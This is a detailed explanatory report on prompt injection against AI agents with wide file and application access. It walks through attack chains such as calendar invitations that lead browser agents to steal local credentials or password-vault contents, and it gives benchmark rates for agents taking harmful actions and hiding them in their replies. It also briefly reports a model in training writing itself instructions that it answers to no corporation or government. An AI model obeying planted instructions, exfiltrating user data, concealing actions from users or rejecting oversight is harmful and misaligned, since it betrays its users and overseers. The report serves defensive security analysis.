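# Prompt injection risks for AI agents with system-wide file and application access

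## What is prompt injection, and why can an AI agent act on it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker adds instructions to the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The model may then follow those instructions as if the software's owner or user had written them. In a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader or a mail program, so injected instructions can cause it to send a message or delete a folder.

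In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the agent will later read while working for somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score each CV. One applicant has put an order to approve the application into their CV, and the model receives it in the same prompt as the recruiter's instruction. CVs, emails, web pages, shared files and web form entries are all untrusted content, meaning text or images that an outsider could have written or changed.

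In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that contained a different instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He based it on SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Some websites are carelessly built to paste whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given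 how the models were then designed.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone other than the user. Most early discussion had assumed that the user was the attacker. They showed that instructions on a web page could steer the Bing chat assistant when a user had that page open beside it. They argued that a model processing outside text is in much the same position as a computer running a stranger's code. They also described personal assistants that would read an attacker's email, collect private data and send it out, though few products could do all of that in early 2023.

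### The agent loop

The software around the model has changed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this software in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. A program called the harness first builds the prompt as a list of items. The list includes OpenAI's system message, definitions of the tools the model may call, the developer's instructions, notes on permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, such as system, developer or user, that indicates how much weight its content should have.

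The harness sends this list to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list to the model again. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model's first call reads the file, and the file's text is added to the context, which is all the input the model has at that moment. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for one request.

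An outsider's text enters at the point where tool output joins the list. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) has a case that shows how. A busy user asks an agent to deal with the night's email, and one of the messages comes from an attacker who wants the user's bank statements. Traced through the loop, the attack looks like this:

1. The context holds the system rules, the tool definitions and the user's request. Nothing in it is hostile.
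2. The model calls the mail tool, the harness runs it with the user's login, and the text of every new message joins the context, the attacker's included.
3. The model receives the whole list again. If the attacker's message sways it, the next call searches the mailbox for bank statements.
4. The harness runs that search like any other, and the statements join the context.
5. A last call sends them to the attacker.

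The user might have wanted any one of these calls on another day. According to Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attacks on agents differ from attacks on plain chatbots partly because the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions, so there is no single forbidden step to catch. The loop itself has no check before the fifth step, but a product can add one. OpenAI, for example, often has its agents ask for confirmation before they send an email.

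### Why the context does not settle who is in charge

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own rules rank highest, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Tool output and quoted text have "No Authority", and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. The application sets the role on each message, so a web page cannot label its own text as a user message.

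A model can mishandle text even when the text is correctly labeled. A database mechanically enforces the separation between commands and input, whereas a model has only learned in training to give some text more weight than other text. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match the specification. David C writes that the problem lies in the technology itself, because an LLM has no separate categories for "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token (a word or part of one).

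Models' internal activity also provides evidence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its answer to the user. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only how the labels affected that activity.

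The researchers next ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning. With all labels removed, the probability was 83%. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and the probability of user text was only 2%. The model's internal representation of who was speaking therefore depended on the style of the writing and almost not at all on the label. In several models, text written like a user's request showed a similar pattern when it arrived as tool output.

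Ye and colleagues also compared this internal confusion with behaviour in 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, that is, send private data to someone who should not have it. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifier registered the least confusion to 70% where it registered the most. This is a correlation, but they could measure the confusion before the model began its reply.

A model may resist a prompt injection because it detects that the instruction came from a web page and therefore carries no authority. That protection would extend to attacks nobody has tried yet. Or the model may have learned what common attacks look like, in which case a new one can get through. Ye and colleagues think that current defences rest mostly on this second kind of learning. Even so, Willison, who named the problem and has followed it since, wrote in June 2026 that the laboratories' training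 did appear to make these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### The confused deputy

A model that follows injected instructions can do harm only because other software accepts its requests. Security researchers call this situation a confused deputy, a term that predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in the same directory as the company's billing records, so it had permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did,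 so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. No line of its code was wrong, and Hardy discusses patches that would not have helped. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

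An agent that works with its user's permissions is a deputy of this kind. In the email example, the attacker has no access to the mailbox, but the agent does. The mail service receives a well-formed request from a valid login and cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted it. File systems, calendars and company databases have the same limitation because they check which account made the request, not what prompted it.

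An agent is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. The compiler handled two separate requests, and an engineer could tie the proper authority to each. In an agent, the user's request and the stranger's text pass through the same model, which produces a tool call with no reliable record of which one prompted it. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers should limit what a confused one can do, since they cannot count on preventing the confusion. That judgement about current models fits what Ye and colleagues measured, but nobody has proved that it must hold for every future design.

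### Jailbreaks, and agents that go wrong unaided

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objects to the common use of "prompt injection" for any trick played on a chatbot, and keeps "jailbreaking" for a user's attempt to get a model to break its maker's rules. An indirect injection makes the agent act against a user who has done nothing wrong, whereas a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor or helps a user who already meant harm. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two ignore injection because they conclude it is the vendor's problem. Usage still varies. Ye and colleagues, for instance, count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a source with more authority.

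Agents can also do damage without an attacker. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and loses every file on it. It lists this kind of misunderstanding separately from being misled by a third party. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. When a context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which can drop a rule such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then continues without that rule.

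Some incidents only partly fit the definition of prompt injection. In September 2026 Willison reported that an OpenAI model in training had added instructions to its own summary, telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. He called this a self-generated prompt injection, although no outsider was involved and OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards. A month earlier he had written about an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an outsider had prepared the files but the model followed no planted instruction. A commenter on the forum Lobsters pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection, and Willison agreed. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because filtering incoming text does not help when an agent has misread its own task. Limiting which files the agent can delete helps with both injected instructions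 and misread tasks.

### Products with wide access

Agents in several kinds of product now have much of their user's authority. At the extreme, agents with system-wide access can read the user's files and act in many applications with the user's rights.

General assistants get access to files and applications through connectors, which are pieces of software that link an agent to another application or to the file system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to a model. If a user connects a mailbox and later a document store, the same agent can read both. A recent example of a general assistant is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced on July 9, 2026. Willison found it "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful".

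An agentic browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, can act on websites where the user is already signed in. Most of its work is reading pages written by strangers. Atlas also has a logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommends for tasks that don't need an account, such as holiday research.

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code run commands on the developer's machine. Codex can run those commands in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. But according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that the user adds through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

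Self-hosted assistants have the broadest access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by Peter Steinberger, spread among developers in January 2026 under three successive names. Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* that it runs on the user's machine and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. According to TechSpot's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, users have to give it access to their files, applications and login credentials to use all of its functions.

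According to its documentation, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator, and by default the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. If several people can message the same agent, each of them can direct it to do anything it has permission to do. The maintainers usually close reports of successful prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. They write that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advise users to start with the least access that works.

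### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison offered a test for dangerous combinations of access that many people now use. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside, meaning any action by which data can leave. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way in, or no way to get the data out.

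The test is hard to pass because a single tool can meet all three conditions. A mailbox connector, for example, holds private email, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and sends mail. Willison found that GitHub's official MCP connector also met all three, since it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. Channels for sending data out are the hardest to count, because any tool that can request a web address can include that data in the request.

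Vendors have fixed many individual products, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. Willison's list of affected products has fourteen entries between April 2023 and February 2025. Those fixes do not help a user who combines separate tools. One connector gives the agent private data, another brings in text written by strangers, and a third lets the agent send data out, but no single vendor has reviewed the combination.

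The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but an agent that doesn't meet all three can still harm its user in other ways. In one of OpenAI's examples, a planted instruction makes an agent searching for apartments recommend the attacker's listing. That attack doesn't require access to private data or a way to send data off the machine. An agent with permission to delete or overwrite files could also do serious damage without sending anything out.

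## What changes when an agent can reach all of a user's files and applications?

Willison's lethal trifecta is a yes-or-no test of whether an agent meets three conditions for data theft. An agent connected to a single mailbox can meet all three, and so can an agent connected to every file and account its user owns, but the second gives an attacker far more to exploit. Counting the possible routes for a leak shows the difference.

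### Counting the routes

An agent can have several untrusted sources, several stores of private data and several outward channels, or ways for data to leave. Any source can combine with any store and any channel, so the numbers multiply:

routes = untrusted sources × private stores × outward channels

A mail summariser might read one mailbox but be unable to send mail, open web addresses or otherwise send data out. It has one source, one store and no channels, so it has 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 routes. An attacker can still corrupt the summary but cannot get the mail out.

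Suppose a general assistant, by contrast, reads text from five places where outsiders can write: email, web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations and chat messages. It can open six private stores: the mailbox, the local disk, a cloud drive, the calendar, a code repository and a password manager. It can send data out in four ways: by emailing it, requesting a web address, posting a comment or sharing a document. That makes 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 routes by which an injected instruction could send private data out.

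| Agent | Sources | Stores | Channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser that cannot send | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same summariser, able to reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General assistant | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |
| General assistant with a seventh store | 5 | 7 | 4 | 140 |
| General assistant with a fifth channel | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
| General assistant with no channels | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The seventh store, perhaps a customer database, adds 5 × 4 = 20 routes. The user who connects it is deciding about a single application and doesn't see the other nineteen routes on the screen. The same store would have added no routes to the summariser that cannot send data.

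The multiplication assumes that text from any source can influence any later tool call. This is true in the agent loop because the harness puts all tool output into one context. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) identifies this shared context as one of two root causes of leaks through MCP connectors. The other is the lack of any fine-grained limit on what a tool may do once the agent calls it. The result is a maximum, because a product that kept calendar text away from the file reader, for example, would have fewer routes.

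Zhao and colleagues also examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers (programs that supply tools to an agent), which they found in public directories. They confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside content, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send data out. Almost all of these tools did only one of the three jobs, and just two did all three. Anyone who reviewed the tools one at a time would therefore have found very few that could leak data by themselves. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the same problem affects an organisation's security rules, because every tool in a chain can comply with policy while the chain as a whole forms a path for data that no single tool could provide. One of its examples is a database query followed by an email.

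These figures count routes and don't measure the probability of a leak. An agent with 120 routes is not 120 times as likely to leak as an agent with one, because the routes do not succeed or fail independently. In the general assistant, 24 of the 120 routes begin with an email. If the model ignores the attacker's email, all 24 fail, and if it follows the email, one attack may leak data from several stores. Routes also differ in how well they work. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each, most of them by pairing popular tools at random, and tried each chain ten times. The formula counts each chain as one route, but the best succeeded eight times and the worst never did, with 36 successes in 100 attempts overall.

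The count is still useful for comparing two set-ups of the same agent or seeing what a new permission adds. Only a count of zero gives any information about likelihood, and only if the list of channels is complete.

### Perplexity Comet: from a calendar invitation to the local disk

Comet is an agentic browser made by Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. On March 3, 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks on agentic browsers under the name PleaseFix, with Comet as the main example. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* gives the full sequence for one of them, in which a stranger's calendar invitation led to the theft of a file from the user's own computer. The attack crossed four boundaries:

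1. The attacker sent the user an invitation that looked like a normal meeting. The user asked Comet to accept it, and the agent read the attacker's text while doing so.
2. That text sent the agent out of the calendar to a web page that the attacker controlled, where further instructions were waiting.
3. Following those instructions, the agent left the web and opened folders on the user's disk. It looked for a file containing credentials, found one and read it.
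4. The agent then requested an address on the attacker's server and included the file's contents in the request. To the browser this was an ordinary page load.

Zenity Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the user did nothing after asking Comet to accept the meeting. In one version, Comet displayed a warning only after the data had been sent. When the task ran in the background, Comet displayed no warning.

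The researchers ran the demonstration with two of their own Google accounts and a file of dummy credentials. They refined the invitation against their own copy of Comet until it worked reliably with many different user requests. They published no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked on a first try. A real attacker could have rehearsed in the same way, since anyone can install the browser and practise on a private account.

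#### Why opening a local file became dangerous

Ordinary browsers can open local files and show a folder's contents when the user types its address, and nobody regards this as a flaw. Zenity Labs confirmed that Comet had the same access to the disk as any other browser and that its agent would browse folders if the user told it to, neither of which broke a security rule.

This ability had been safe because the user decided when to use it. Comet's agent could instead open a folder whenever it concluded that the task required one. The attacker could therefore reach files without breaking into the file system, by changing the agent's idea of what accepting a meeting involved. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* notes the same shift from a user's explicit permission to an agent's inference about what the user wants. It adds that nearly any written content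 could have carried the instructions in place of the invitation.

A second change is that the text of any file the agent opens enters its context, and the next tool call can send that text to another website. When a person opens the same file in a browser tab, the text stays on the screen. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem when it used a legitimate permission on the billing file for an illegitimate purpose.

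Agents weaken the separation between websites in much the same way. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one site from directly reading another site's data. But an agent working in two tabs, such as a recipe page and a mailbox, can read both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could get the agent to read another site's data. In the route count, every site where the user is signed in may therefore be a private store, even if the user has never installed a connector.

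#### The fix, and the gaps in it

Zenity Labs reported the file theft on October 22, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report on December 4 and issued a fix on January 23, 2026. Four days later, Zenity Labs found that the fix blocked the demonstration's method of opening files, but the agent could still reach the file system by another route. Perplexity issued a second patch on February 11, and Zenity Labs confirmed that it worked on February 13, 114 days after the original report.

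The resulting rule bars the agent from opening or working in local file addresses, regardless of the prompt. Users can still open those addresses themselves. Because Perplexity put the rule in the browser's code, it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. The company also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, which Zenity Labs considers a softer protection.

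Later research has cast doubt on how much the rule covers. Zenity's undated page *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers bypassed the file block twice. One bypass used the gap from January. The other is not in the timeline Zenity Labs published in March, so the researchers probably found it after confirming the second patch. Zenity reported additional bypasses to Perplexity but does not say whether Perplexity has closed them. A rule in ordinary software applies whatever the model decides, but only to the cases its programmers thought to include.

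Even a complete block on local files would remove only one store, which accounts for 20 of the 120 routes in the general assistant described earlier. Zenity's researchers demonstrated the remaining risk by using a calendar invitation to target the password manager 1Password instead of the disk. A companion post in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series explains that Comet had no firm boundary to stop the agent from working inside sensitive sites after an outsider's text had influenced it. The agent could therefore open the user's vault on the web, reveal stored passwords and send them out.

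Hall and Sen (2026), writing for 1Password in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, explain that the attack worked only while the extension was unlocked, when the agent could do whatever a signed-in user could do. They say it did not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls. The extension fills in a password only on a matching site, handles one item at a time, and does nothing while locked. 1Password added a setting that lets users turn off automatic sign-in to the web vault. According to Zenity's announcement, 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser. The Decoder pointed out that some of the two companies' fixes were optional, which left the default configuration exposed.

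The route count also understates the risk of connecting a password manager. The formula counts it as one store among six, but an attacker who obtains its contents may be able to reach other accounts that the user never connected to the agent.

#### Accident or design

In August 2026, Zenity presented a wider set of PleaseFix attacks at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that these affected Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge, as well as Comet. Zenity lists outcomes ranging from stolen data to control of the user's machine.

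In the conference talk *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) argues that the openings behind these attacks are "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Browser makers spent decades building separations between websites, and between the web and the local machine. In Bargury's account, the developers of agentic browsers have deliberately removed some of these separations and rely mainly on training the model to behave safely. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Comet's history gives the argument some support. Perplexity blocked the agent from local files while leaving them available to the user, so the browser could evidently work without giving the agent that access.

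Perplexity had the security firm Trail of Bits attack Comet before its launch, and the firm managed to get email out of a test account. In Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the firm with helping to find and close those gaps. The file theft came to light afterwards. Such tests find particular ways of misleading an agent, and a product can pass them while the agent still has access it doesn't need.

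The same kind of exposure has appeared in developers' tools, many of which now contain a browser for the agent. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, reported on October 29 that flaws in two such tools could expose a developer's whole disk. Neither tool had a patch at the time.

### PromptFiction: one flaw, two configurations

Comet's case shows what an agent could reach in one configuration. A flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, allows a direct comparison between configurations, because the same attack did more or less damage depending on what the user had installed. The company Oasis Security named the flaw PromptFiction and described it in July 2026, after Anthropic had fixed it.

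*PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes how one click on a crafted link opened Claude Desktop and submitted an attacker's prompt. The user had no chance to read the prompt and did not have to press "send". Most indirect injections reach the model as tool output, but this one arrived as the user's own message, so even a model that handled the difference between user messages and tool output perfectly would have had reason to obey it.

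Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* compares a bare installation with one that includes Anthropic's own file connector:

| Installation | What the attacker could reach | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with no connectors | Past conversations and the assistant's memory of the user | Copy them and send them out |
| With the file connector | The same, plus local files | Read and change files, leave changes that outlast the session, and run code on the machine |

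Even the default installation could expose sensitive data. People discuss their health, money and relationships with an assistant, and Luz notes that a work account's history may include source code, customer data and unreleased plans. The application also had an outward channel from the start, so the attacker didn't need the user to connect anything. Its route count was two, because it had one source, two stores and one channel.

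The file connector added a third store and so a third route for data to leave. The risk grew much more than that count suggests, because the attacker could now alter the machine as well as copy from it. Code that runs under the user's account can generally open whatever the user can open, so the damage is no longer limited to the connected stores. The formula counts only routes for data to leave, so permission to write or execute needs to be assessed separately.

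Some configurations of the file connector ask the user to approve each change to a file. Oasis Security found that an unwanted change could still get through as part of a change the user had asked for and expected to approve.

Anthropic released its fix in version 1.1.2321. A link can still open Claude Desktop with a prompt already typed in, but the user now has to send it. This blocks the attack at its entry point and leaves the stores and channels unchanged, whereas Perplexity's fix for Comet removed a store. Anthropic's fix also depends on users reading prompts before they send them. Oasis Security found the flaw, and another researcher had independently reported it to Anthropic.

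### Who is responsible when a user combines connectors?

Anthropic treated PromptFiction as a fault in its own product, but it took a different view of an attack that the browser security company LayerX published on February 9, 2026. That attack also involved Claude Desktop and access to the local machine.

The attack exploited Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP connectors that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, these extensions run outside any sandbox, with full privileges on the computer. In the demonstration, a user with a calendar connector and a second connector that could run commands asked Claude to check recent events and deal with them. One event contained instructions from an outsider, and Claude followed them by using the second connector to run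 the outsider's code on the machine. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and its researcher Roy Paz gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the connectors as a tool for local development. The attack required a user who had deliberately installed both connectors and allowed them to run without asking, and Anthropic advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. In a fuller statement in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic said that the user's configuration choices and the existing controls on their system define the security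 boundary.

LayerX objects that Claude, not the user, decided how to combine the connectors the user chose. LayerX sees no legitimate reason for calendar text to reach a program that runs commands unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that people have to give these tools deep access to get any benefit from them, but the companies that make them disclaim responsibility when something goes wrong. He called for a "shared responsibility" model stating who must secure each layer.

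Anthropic and LayerX agree on the facts but disagree about how far a permission extends. When a user lets one connector read the calendar and another run commands, Anthropic considers that approval to cover what the two do together. LayerX argues that it doesn't cover running a command that a stranger wrote into the calendar.

Outside experts quoted in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) were also divided. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, says that agents exist to chain actions together. He thinks companies should control which extensions their staff install, but he also wants better permission boundaries from Anthropic. Steven Eric Fisher, formerly of Walmart, spreads the blame more widely and points to the lack of a common standard for what an agent may do on a desktop. Frank Dickson of the research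 firm IDC attributes the problem to a young company's inexperience and rejects the idea that it is unavoidable with agents. Rock Lambros, who heads the security firm RockCyber, says Anthropic knew how to contain an agent because it had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, yet it released Desktop Extensions without one.

LayerX overstated the difference between Claude's extensions and agentic browsers. Its head of product strategy, Eyal Arazi, told CSO Online that the problem was specific to Anthropic, because agentic browsers are insulated from the operating system and a compromised one does not give access to local files. Three weeks later, Zenity published the Comet case, in which a browser agent did give access to local files. Claude's extensions did, however, have broader privileges than a browser.

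Anthropic's position is strongest for a developer who knowingly installs a connector that runs commands and then turns off its confirmation prompts, because that removes the check that could have stopped the attack. The position is weaker for someone who adds extensions one by one from the vendor's marketplace. The risk comes from combinations of connectors, which grow faster than the number of connectors. Six connectors form 15 pairs and seven form 21, so few users could review them all. Claude Desktop handles both the calendar text and the command that follows from it, so it is the best place to check that combination. This supports dividing responsibility roughly as Paz suggests, with users responsible for what they connect and the vendor for which combinations run without confirmation.

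Companies currently differ on which of these problems they should fix. Perplexity accepted the Comet report as critical and changed its browser, although the agent had used only the abilities it was designed to have. 1Password considered the browser at fault but still gave its customers a new setting. Anthropic restored the user's control where a prompt had been sent without consent, but declined to act where the user had already given permission.

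Vendors are offering agents more access. When Perplexity launched an agent called Computer in February 2026, Fortune (2026) contrasted it with tools like OpenClaw because it ran in the cloud rather than on a machine with deep access to the user's files and settings. In March, weeks after barring Comet's agent from local files, Perplexity introduced a version of Computer that runs on a machine such as a Mac mini and can use the files and applications there. Slashdot's *Perplexity's 'Personal Computer' Lets AI Agents Access Your Local Files* lists its safeguards as user approval for sensitive actions, a log of what the agent does, and a kill switch. The approval step resembles the user consent that LayerX wanted Anthropic to require, but its value depends on which actions Perplexity counts as sensitive.

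## How often do injected instructions succeed in tests?

Zenity Labs published no success rate for its attack on Comet, but other researchers have tried to measure how often injections work against agents in general. They plant instructions in emails, files and web pages, run an agent on each one, and calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

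Four studies from 2026 report attack success rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 90.5%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from the tests, because the researchers attacked different software, obtained their attacks in different ways and defined success differently.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest dataset comes from a three-week public competition on a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

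Participants worked on 41 prepared scenarios. Each began partway through a conversation, after an agent had started an ordinary task for a user. The latest tool output contained a gap, such as the body of a stranger's email, and the participant wrote the text to fill it. The model then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action was always close to the user's task. For example, if the agent was fixing a bug, the attacker might want it to add a backdoor to the same code.

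Participants also had to conceal the attack. Most users read only an agent's final reply, because the log of its tool calls is long and hard to follow, and a reply that mentions a strange instruction gives them a chance to react. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the final reply on whether it hid the attack and, in some scenarios, whether it misled the user about the agent's actions. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

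The concealment rule makes the published rates much lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the rule in about 53% of those, giving the published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met the rule in only 23.7% of its harmful actions, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. In many attacks, disclosure doesn't protect the user, because telling the user about an emailed bank statement afterward doesn't undo the leak.

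#### Results by type of agent

Dziemian and colleagues divided the scenarios into three settings. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against tool-use agents, which called specialised tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or home automation. The rate was 3.13% for computer-use agents, which worked through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents.

The coding result may partly reflect how the researchers built the scenarios. They based the coding conversations on transcripts of real agents, whereas a language model simulated some of the tool output in other settings. They suggest that the models had seen more material like the real transcripts in their safety training. Some models also reversed the average order of computer use and tool use. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for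 computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its rate for tool use.

Models also differed in the number of scenarios in which they failed. The main competition used 37 of the 41 scenarios, and participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

#### Which way the limits point

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. Their participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew exactly which tool call would count as a success, and could see the result and try again. The organisers asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally protect some models. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the 13 models, so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. When they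 later replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, a Chinese model, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

Other features of the competition lower the rates. A real attacker can sometimes continue over several turns and need not always hide the result. The rate is also an average over all participants, including beginners and people testing half-formed ideas. It rises to 12.8% when counting only the 67,634 attempts on which participants asked for a verdict. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to what one practised attacker could achieve, and calling them an "upper bound" is too strong.

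Several developers of the tested models helped design the competition, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking.

### LivePI: a complete installation

The competition tested models inside prepared conversations and left out most of the software that surrounds a real agent. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a complete product, the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw. The researchers installed it on a rented server and gave it a live browser, a Gmail account, accounts on three chat services, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. It could also fetch public code repositories. The accounts and money were real, but the researchers controlled them.

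They wrote 169 attacks in advance and ran each of them with five different models in charge of the agent. The attacker had one of five goals:

- find wallet information on the disk and email it out
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run the attacker's program
- summarise recent private emails and forward the summary
- transfer cryptocurrency

A language model judged each run. The researchers also checked sent mail, transaction records or security settings when achieving the goal would leave a trace there.

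Across all 169 cases, the success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are for OpenClaw without the extra defence that the researchers also built. The results varied much more by entry point than by model:

| Entry point | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
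| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

#### Why group chat always worked

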